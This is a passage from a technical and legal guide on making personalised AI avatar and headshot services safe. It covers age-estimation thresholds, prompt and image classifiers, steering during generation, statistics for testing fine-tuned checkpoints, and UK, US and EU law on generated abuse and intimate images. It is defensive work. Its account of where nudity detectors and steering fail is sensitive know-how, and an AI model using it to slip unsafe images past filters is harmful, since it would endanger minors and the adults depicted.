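A cut-off of 18 would work badly even if age estimates were off by only 2.6 years on average. If the estimates followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about 38% of 17-year-olds would be estimated at 18 or more. With a cut-off of 25, only 0.7% would pass. This is why services set the threshold well above the legal age. Under this rule, which NIST calls Challenge-T, anyone with an estimated age of T or more passes, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way.

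Real errors do not follow a bell curve exactly. The table gives results for five of the algorithms in the August 2025 edition. The rates for 17-year-olds are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, and the rates for adults cover ages 18 to 71.

| Developer | Average error at 18–24 (years) | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 (%) | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 (%) | Adults sent for more checks at 25 (%) | Adults sent for more checks at 28 (%) |
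|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Regula (000) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| Yoti (003) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| ROC (001) | 3.2 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 5.9 | 52.2 | 26.3 | 4.8 | 10.7 |

Idemia's algorithm has the average error assumed in the bell-curve example, yet at a threshold of 25 it passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, not the 0.7% the example predicts. The average error doesn't show how often an estimator makes the large overestimates that let minors pass. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) similarly notes that accuracy drops sharply in adolescence, so research on detecting minors reports how often an estimator misclassifies them as adults.

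Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 cuts the number of missed 17-year-olds by more than half for every algorithm in the table except the weakest, where the cut is almost exactly half. It also sends another 5 or 6 in every 100 adults for more checks. That share would be larger for an avatar app whose customers are mostly in their twenties, because the NIST average gives equal weight to every age up to 71.

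Newer algorithms have since entered the test. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a threshold of 25 in the results of 15 May 2026 (1.7% ± 1.0 percentage point). The article doesn't give the ages covered, so this rate can't be compared with the table's figures for 17-year-olds to measure progress.

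There is also no single best algorithm. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings shift with the weight given to each age, demographics, image resolution and the threshold. Most algorithms in Hanaoka and colleagues' tests were more likely to pass underage girls than underage boys. At a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm passed 7% of female 17-year-olds born in East Africa, compared with 0.3% of males. A service that looked only at the overall rate would miss this difference, and female customers also reported most of the sexualised avatars.

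Photo quality also affects the accuracy of age estimates. Jumio's algorithm had an average error of 3.4 years on immigration-office photographs and 5.6 years on webcam pictures from border crossings. A set of selfies will contain photographs of similarly varied quality.

Age estimates from 15 photographs of one person are not independent, because they can share the same error. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. The estimates varied from day to day but were consistently too high, often by about five years. Averaging them would have reduced the daily variation but not the shared error. For uploads, it is safer to act on the lowest estimate in the set than on the mean.

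A photograph of known age can reduce the shared error. In the NIST slides, giving the estimator an earlier picture of the same person and her age in it cut Idemia's average error from 3.02 to 1.99 years and Neurotechnology's from 5.49 to 3.63. A service that has already checked a customer's identity document has such a picture and could use it to judge whether an upload dates from the customer's adult life, although this would need testing on ordinary selfies.

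Age estimates still shouldn't decide borderline cases alone. Novikov and colleagues, whose company runs an age estimator on live traffic, wrote in 2025 that the company allows wide margins and does not use the estimated age directly. If the estimate for one photograph falls below the threshold, the simplest response is to leave that photograph out and ask for a recent one.

The service also has to reject photographs with nudity, using the same kind of detector that later checks the finished images. The detector will accept harmless beach photographs, so the upload page should also ask for photographs in varied, ordinary clothing.

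### Checks on the prompt

A prompt check compares the customer's text with a list of forbidden words, or passes it to a classifier trained to recognise sexual or otherwise harmful requests. It is fast and runs before the service spends money on generating images. In apps like Lensa, where customers choose a ready-made style, the company writes the prompts itself and can review them all in advance.

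A harmless prompt can still produce a harmful image. Alam and colleagues explain that biases in the training data can cause the text encoder to link an ordinary prompt to unsafe content. In a personal model, the trigger word adds another link, which a text classifier cannot detect because it was trained on language and has never processed that customer's photographs.

A related approach changes how the model processes harmful prompts instead of refusing them. In a 2025 workshop paper, Kizitskyi and Turuta trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that moves the internal vectors of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts that produced harmful output fell from 31% to 16%. The training pairs all began with a harmful prompt, so the experiment gives no reason to expect an effect when a customer requests a business portrait.

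### Steering during generation

Steering can help with such a request, because it works on the half-finished picture. It builds on classifier-free guidance, the usual way of making a picture follow its prompt. At each step, the software estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference. A safety term subtracts a further difference, the one that a description of the unwanted content would make:

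ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t) + ω · [ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t)] − κ · [ε_θ(x_t, c_s, t) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t)]

Here c is the customer's prompt, c_s describes the unwanted content, and ω and κ set how strongly each influences the image. The c_s term has little effect if κ is too small, but can distort pictures that would have been harmless anyway if κ is too large. Some versions therefore apply the term only where the picture seems to be moving towards the unwanted content.

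ESD, the concept-erasure method, also uses the last bracket, but as a training target, whereas here the software recalculates it for every picture. Fine-tuning on a customer's photographs therefore can't remove the safety term, but it could weaken the term, because the bracket's estimates come from the tuned weights and tuning may have changed what the model associates with c_s. How much this matters for personal models is an open question.

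Newer generators make steering less convenient. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still makes separate estimates with and without the prompt, while FLUX.1 [dev] produces the guided result in a single pass. Fast models that need only one to four steps usually have the guidance trained into their weights. Adding a safety term to FLUX.1 [dev] or these fast models would take extra passes and slow them down, and a four-step model offers only four chances to correct the picture.

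Ziv and Sharif also found that fast models often produced unsafe images at a higher rate than the slower models they came from, and that cutting the number of steps consistently raised the rate. They used prompts meant to elicit such images, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about headshots. A service that switches to a faster version of its base model should still repeat its safety tests, since the old results may no longer hold.

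### How image classifiers decide

After generation, classifiers examine each picture before the customer sees it. Three common designs reach their decisions differently.

NudeNet is an object detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Ziv and Sharif counted a picture as unsafe if at least one box had a label from a fixed list of explicit classes and a high enough confidence score.

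The safety checker released with early versions of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, the pair of networks that gives pictures and captions comparable vectors. It compares the picture's vector v with stored vectors u_k, each of which stands for an unwanted concept, and flags the picture if

cos(v, u_k) > τ_k

for any k. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ_k is the cut-off for that concept. The checker judges the picture as a whole and doesn't indicate which part caused the flag.

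A vision-language classifier, such as LLaVA-Guard, combines an image encoder with a language model. It takes an image and a written policy and generates a verdict. The policy can cover pose, clothing and context, which a list of body parts leaves out. The verdict is harder to predict because it depends on the policy's wording and on what the language model learned to classify as acceptable.

The main weakness of a nudity detector is that it misses sexualised pictures of clothed people. NudeNet flags nothing if none of the listed body parts is visible. Of the 30 avatars Heikkilä counted, 14 were sexualised but clothed, so even a perfect nudity detector would have passed them.

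A headshot service can narrow this gap because it knows what the customer ordered. It can use a vision-language classifier to check that each image shows the person from the chest up in the requested suit, and discard any that don't. This also catches images in which the model ignored the prompt. An app that sells portraits in fantasy costumes has no clear standard to check against.

### Detectors on generated pictures

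Developers trained many of these classifiers on photographs, and generated pictures can differ from them enough to cause errors. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared classifiers on real pictures from the web and on AI-generated ones, using the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.833 on real pictures and 0.727 on generated ones. NudeNet also did worse on generated pictures.

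Kizitskyi and Turuta cite earlier work in which the accuracy of typical detectors fell from about 98% on real images to about 86% on synthetic ones. However, two vision-language models did better on generated images, as did MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on such images. A service should ask what kind of images a detector was trained on before relying on its advertised accuracy.

Filters may also wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks, and two of them wrongly flagged significantly more pictures of women than of men. Artworks are very different from business portraits, but if the same bias applies to avatars, women would lose more of their harmless pictures, and a service's own statistics would exaggerate the difference between women and men in sexualised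 outputs.

### What the error rates mean for an order

Alam and colleagues combined two detectors, NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, and compared their results with human judgement on 250 images covering nudity and four kinds of violent content. Three people labelled each image as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided its label. For nudity, the detectors wrongly flagged 12% of the safe images and missed 10% of the unsafe ones.

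Suppose a service generates 1,000 images and 10 of them are unsafe:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsafe images | 9 | 1 |
| 990 harmless images | 119 | 871 |

Only 9 of the 128 blocked images, or 7%, are unsafe. Alam and colleagues report a good F1 score of 0.86 for nudity, but their error rates imply that roughly 40% of the images in that test were unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe, the same detectors would have had an F1 score of about 0.13.

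Although 119 false alarms would be a serious problem for a content moderator who removes people's own photographs, a headshot service can discard the flagged pictures and generate more, which takes a little computing time. At these rates, it would need to generate about 115 pictures to deliver 100. It makes sense for the service to accept many false alarms in return for fewer misses.

Missed images are more worrying. If 1% of pictures are unsafe and failures are independent, 63% of unfiltered 100-picture orders would contain at least one unsafe picture. With the filter, 11% still would, so a service with 10,000 customers would send an unsafe picture to about 1,100 of them. More unsafe pictures get through when the model produces more of them, so a filter works best on a personal model that rarely fails.

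These rates are uncertain. If the five categories were the same size, the nudity results are based on about 50 images, and the 10% miss rate on about two missed images. The true miss rate could easily be 5% or 20%. The images also didn't come from models tuned on one person.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. Two detectors that each missed 10% independently would both miss only 1%, though their combined false alarms would rise from 12% to about 23%. In practice, detectors tend to fail on the same pictures. Ziv and Sharif report that NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker gave consistent results. That agreement is reassuring for research, but it suggests that using both adds less protection than the 1% figure implies.

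The total number of flags in an order is also informative. A harmless order of 100 pictures should produce about 12 false alarms. If one customer's model produces 28 flags, which is what these detectors would give with 20 unsafe pictures, the service has good reason to withhold the whole order and examine the model. Some customers' clothing or build may cause more false alarms than average, so the service should investigate a high count before drawing a conclusion.

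A service can screen photographs, prompts and finished images on its own servers, but people who run a personal model on their own computers have only the safeguards built into their software and the model.

### Apparent age in the finished picture

Checking age is harder on a generated portrait than on an uploaded photograph. The four main datasets NIST (2026) uses to evaluate age estimators all consist of real photographs, so its error rates don't measure how the same algorithms perform on generated faces.

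Novikov and colleagues found that their company's age estimator tracked true age fairly consistently on real customers but gave much more erratic results on generated portraits. On the same FLUX.1 [dev] pictures, estimates from a public tool called MiVOLO were far above or below the prompted age much more often than the company's were. Because the study compared estimates with the age in the prompt, it can't distinguish a portrait that really looks too young from one whose age the estimator misjudged.

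The age classifier that Wei and colleagues used mostly confused neighbouring age groups. Such errors can be harmless in research, but in a safety check the most serious error is confusing the group just below 20 with the group just above it.

Small faces add to the difficulty. NIST's results page now highlights error by the number of pixels between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. A full-length avatar may have only a few dozen pixels between the pupils. MiVOLO addresses this by examining the body as well as the face, as *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* explains.

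If the age estimate for someone in an uploaded photograph is doubtful, the service can ask for a document or another photograph. It has to discard a doubtful generated picture because the person in it has no true age to check.

A high threshold therefore affects young customers most. With the threshold set at 25, the Idemia and Regula algorithms passed only 10% and 12% of real 20-year-olds. If they did the same with generated faces, a service would discard nearly nine in ten accurate portraits of a 20-year-old. Lowering the threshold for customers of that age would let through more of the images the check is meant to stop. A service that can't accept this loss could restrict personal models to somewhat older adults, for whom the same threshold would discard fewer accurate portraits.

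## Testing a personal model within the law

A service can discard every flagged portrait without learning whether its own training caused them. Outsiders could not determine this for Lensa, but a service can, because it has both the base model and the checkpoints. The test needs only ordinary prompts for office portraits and café scenes.

### Comparing the base model with its checkpoints

The subjects should be several women and men who have agreed in writing to the training, the test, and the chance that some pictures will show them undressed. They should all be 35 or older, so that even a picture that makes them look 11 years younger still shows an adult. This leaves the youngest customers untested, which is another reason for a service to consider carefully whether to accept them.

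The tester trains one model per subject with the service's normal settings and saves several checkpoints, for example after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 steps. The tester then runs the same everyday prompts, each naming ordinary clothes, on the base model and every checkpoint, using the same seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise). Image size and generation settings also have to stay the same, or the pictures won't be comparable even with matching seeds.

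Each prompt comes in three versions: one with the trigger word and class word, one with the class word alone, and one with no person, such as "an empty café". The base model gets only the class word in prompts where a checkpoint gets both. If the tuning used a LoRA, a run at adapter strength zero should reproduce the base model's pictures. If it doesn't, something besides the tuning has changed.

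Software should score each picture before anyone opens it and count a blocked picture as a failure instead of quietly generating a replacement. If one picture triggers both the nudity detector and the check for people who look underage, the whole run has to stop.

Five results are worth recording:

- **Nudity:** the share of pictures the detector flags.
- **Skin exposure:** bare skin as a share of the visible person, leaving out the face.
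- **Apparent age against true age:** the average gap in years, and the share of pictures below the service's age cut-off.
- **Likeness:** resemblance to photographs held out of training.
- **Fit to the prompt:** whether the requested clothes, place and pose appear.

Detector errors affect the measured rates for both models, so the difference between the rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The errors don't cancel completely, because tuning can change the style of the pictures and the detector may be less accurate on the new style.

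### Which result points to which cause

| Result | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The base model fails about as often as the checkpoints | The base model's defaults | The base model |
| Failures grow with training, but only with the trigger word, and prompt fit drops | Overtraining | The checkpoint |
| Failures with the trigger word start early and repeat clothes from the photographs | A constant feature in the photographs | The photographs and captions |
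| Failures grow with the class word alone | Language drift | Prior preservation or drift correction |
| Pictures without people take on the subject's colours or surroundings | Concept bleed | The length of training and the size of the LoRA |
| Nudity flags increase before likeness does | A weakened safeguard | Where the safeguard sits during training |
| Apparent age stays near that of the photographs, whatever age the prompt gives | Photographs from one period of life | The photographs |
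| Apparent age moves towards the twenties as likeness fades | The base model's default ages | The base model, or the age stated in the prompt |

These are only possible causes, and two of them often act together. The sign of a weakened safeguard, for instance, comes from Kim and colleagues' models tuned on cartoons, and a model tuned on faces may behave differently. To confirm a cause, the tester has to change one thing, retrain, and rerun the same prompts and seeds. It also helps to train a control model on a lamp for the same number of steps. If failures for "woman" increase in that model too, the subject's photographs are not the cause.

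Matching seeds also make the statistics sharper. Imagine 300 pairs of pictures in which the detector flags 6 from the base model and 18 from a checkpoint. Four pairs have flags on both sides, 14 only on the tuned side and 2 only on the base side. If tuning made no difference, each of the 16 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more landing on the tuned side is

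(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.2%

so luck is a poor explanation. That is a finding about one training run on one person, however. Laria and colleagues found large differences between subjects, which is why the test needs several people and, ideally, more than one run for each.

### What 300 clean images can show

Suppose the final checkpoint produces 300 images without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean images in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

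p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 images the answer is 0.99%, so a model that failed once in every 100 images would still pass this test about one time in 20.

| Images tested, with no failures | Highest compatible rate | Failures in a million images at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A service that fills 10,000 orders of 100 images each could therefore pass a 300-image test and still produce nearly 10,000 failures among its million images. One failure in the 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

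The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which they seldom are. Take 30 prompts with ten seeds each, and suppose that results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 images then carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 158

independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.9%. Using 300 different prompts with one seed each avoids most of this problem. It does nothing about a detector that misses failures.

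A bigger difficulty is that an avatar service trains a new model for every customer. If 2% of those models failed in half their pictures and the rest never failed, the average failure rate would be 1%. A tester who took all 300 images from one randomly chosen model would see no failures 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a tester who took one image from each of 300 models. A small test before launch can catch a bad training recipe, but the service will find rare bad models only if it counts the flagged images in every order.

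### Why nobody may test for sexual images of minors

Companies can't directly measure the most serious failure, a model producing sexual images of minors. Generating such an image to see whether a model can do it means making illegal material, and a safety purpose does not generally excuse that. The UK government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that criminal liability for creating and possessing these images prevented developers from testing their safeguards. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) described companies as legally blocked from such tests, or at significant legal risk if they ran them.

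In the UK, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers create defences for people they authorise to test whether a system can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of adults without consent. The government has named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it until ministers have made regulations and authorised that particular tester. Parliament must approve the regulations under the draft affirmative procedure, which is described in a memorandum published by UK Parliament. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation.

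The list of offences that the scheme can cover includes the new offence for generators of child abuse images, but omits the one for generators of intimate images of adults and a new offence concerning pornography in which someone appears to be under 16. Ministers can add offences to the list. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government wanted that power so that the defence could keep up with changes in the law.

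Everyone else has to rely on indirect tests:

- A tester can measure nudity and apparent age separately, using clothed, everyday prompts for adults who are well over 18.
- An erased object can stand in for erased sexual content. If golf balls return after tuning on a consenting adult, the recipe can undo at least that erasure.
- Age checks can run on ordinary photographs of real adults near the service's cut-off.
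- The base model's documentation can show how its developer filtered the training data.

None of these shows how often both faults occur in the same picture. If 2% of pictures were sexualised and 3% made an adult look underage, multiplying the two rates would predict that 0.06% had both faults. But multiplying assumes that the faults are unrelated, and a model that doesn't follow its prompt may well produce both at once. Because a company has no lawful way to check the estimate, it should treat an increase in either fault as a reason to withdraw the checkpoint.

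### Where the law turns on intent or knowledge

The failures described here are unintended, and many of the relevant offences depend on what a person intended or knew. This gives some protection to a user who is surprised by an image, but much less if they keep it after seeing it.

**Images that appear to show minors.** Under the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978, a computer-made image that looks like a photograph counts as showing a child if that is the impression it gives, even if the model was trained on photographs of an adult. English courts have treated "making" such an image as a deliberate act by someone who knows that it is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. That description is hard to apply to an unforeseen output from a harmless prompt, but much easier to apply to running the prompt again after seeing the result.

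US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Possessing them is an offence only if the person acted knowingly. In the EU, a 2011 directive requires member states to criminalise the intentional production and possession of such material. It covers realistic images of children and images of people who appear to be children, but leaves countries some choice over exceptions, so the details depend on national law.

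Since 6 November 2026, England and Wales have had a further offence for realistic pornography showing sexual activity between at least two people. It applies if a reasonable person would think that one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) guidance describes a defence for someone who had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was, and another for someone who was sent it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. It is doubtful that a picture from someone's own model counts as "sent", so users may not be able to rely on the second defence.

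**Intimate images of adults.** Creating a realistic intimate image of an adult became an offence in England and Wales on 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026) describes the offence as covering intentional creation without consent. If a customer ordered a business portrait and received an unrequested nude avatar of themselves, its creation would not easily fit that description.

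The US Take It Down Act of 2025 mainly covers publication. It criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms built around users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An app that returns portraits privately may fall outside the platform rules, but one with a public gallery is more likely to be covered. The UK has had a similar 48-hour duty since 29 June 2026.

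A 2024 EU directive also focuses on making manipulated intimate images public without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and in 2026 lawmakers began considering a ban on systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent. A company with European customers needs to check the text in force.

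An accident helps a defendant least under section 99 of the UK Act, in force since 29 June 2026. The section covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies something for use as a generator of intimate images, and the test is what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances. The maximum sentence is three years. Defendants are not liable if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent.

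The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), calls such generators nudification tools. A headshot app is very different, but if it kept producing nudes after months of complaints, its provider would find that harder to explain. Dated test results, withdrawn checkpoints and filter records are the obvious evidence that a provider took reasonable steps.

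Section 72 creates a separate offence for generators of child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ministers had not set a start date by late August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

The Act gives developers less protection than the factsheet suggests. A "thing" includes electronic information, so a LoRA file would qualify. The defence of not knowing, and having no cause to suspect, covers people who possess or supply a generator but not those who make or adapt one. A developer's main protection is therefore the requirement that the thing was made or adapted "for use for creating" such images. A portrait model does not obviously meet that requirement, but a developer who keeps supplying a checkpoint after learning what it produces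 is taking a needless risk.

### When an unwanted image appears

A nude portrait of someone who is plainly an adult is a fault to fix. The user should stop the run, delete the picture and, if the subject is someone else, tell them. The service can record the checkpoint, the date and the detector's result without keeping the picture. If the subject's age looks at all doubtful, everyone should treat the image as potentially illegal.

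The user should stop generation at once, including any queued pictures, and shouldn't run the prompt again to see whether the result was a fluke. They also shouldn't take a screenshot, send the image to the app's support desk, upload it to another classifier or post it to ask for advice.

A user who posts an output could also lose their account. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that rules from the regulator Ofcom would require platforms to ban adults who share child abuse images, with a possible exception for people who promptly report unwanted ones. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

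The official reporting channels in the US are the police and the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the UK, they are the police and, for material found online, the Internet Watch Foundation. People in EU countries can contact the police or their national hotline. The user should describe what happened and wait for instructions before attaching anything.

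An ordinary user has no general right to keep the image as evidence. US federal law offers a narrow defence to a possession charge if the person had fewer than three images, acted promptly and in good faith, and let nobody except law enforcement have access to them. The person must also have either taken reasonable steps to destroy each image or reported the matter and given law enforcement access to each image. Software that makes four pictures at a time could exceed the two-image limit in one batch.

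The Ministry of Justice considers that possession can include an image in a personal account or cloud storage. Generating a sexualised image of a child can itself be an offence, even during testing, so individuals should not prompt a model to see whether it produces one. They can check the training images and captions instead, and stop using the model if such an image appears unexpectedly. The Internet Watch Foundation accepts reports of this material, and a solicitor can advise on what to do with the file.

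The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) says that providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. The definition of a provider covers electronic communication and remote computing services. A company that runs customers' models on its own servers may well be one, and should get legal advice before its first incident.

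Under PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a report counts as a request to preserve the reported content for one year. The provider must keep the files secure and may keep them longer. A provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first failure, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. The law does not require providers to monitor users or scan for reportable material, so a service that screens every picture does so by choice, but what it finds can trigger the duty to report.

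Federal law also limits providers' liability for reporting and preserving the material, with exceptions, according to Counsel Stack's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*. The protection is tied to those responsibilities and doesn't permit engineers to pass the image around, attach it to a bug report or use it to train a filter. A company outside the US can't assume that the protection applies.

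Inside the company, one or two trained people should handle the report. They should block delivery, lock the checkpoint so that nobody can generate images with it, and ask the authorities before deleting it. Engineers can look for the cause in the captions, the training settings and the scores already recorded for other pictures, but they should not try to reproduce the image.
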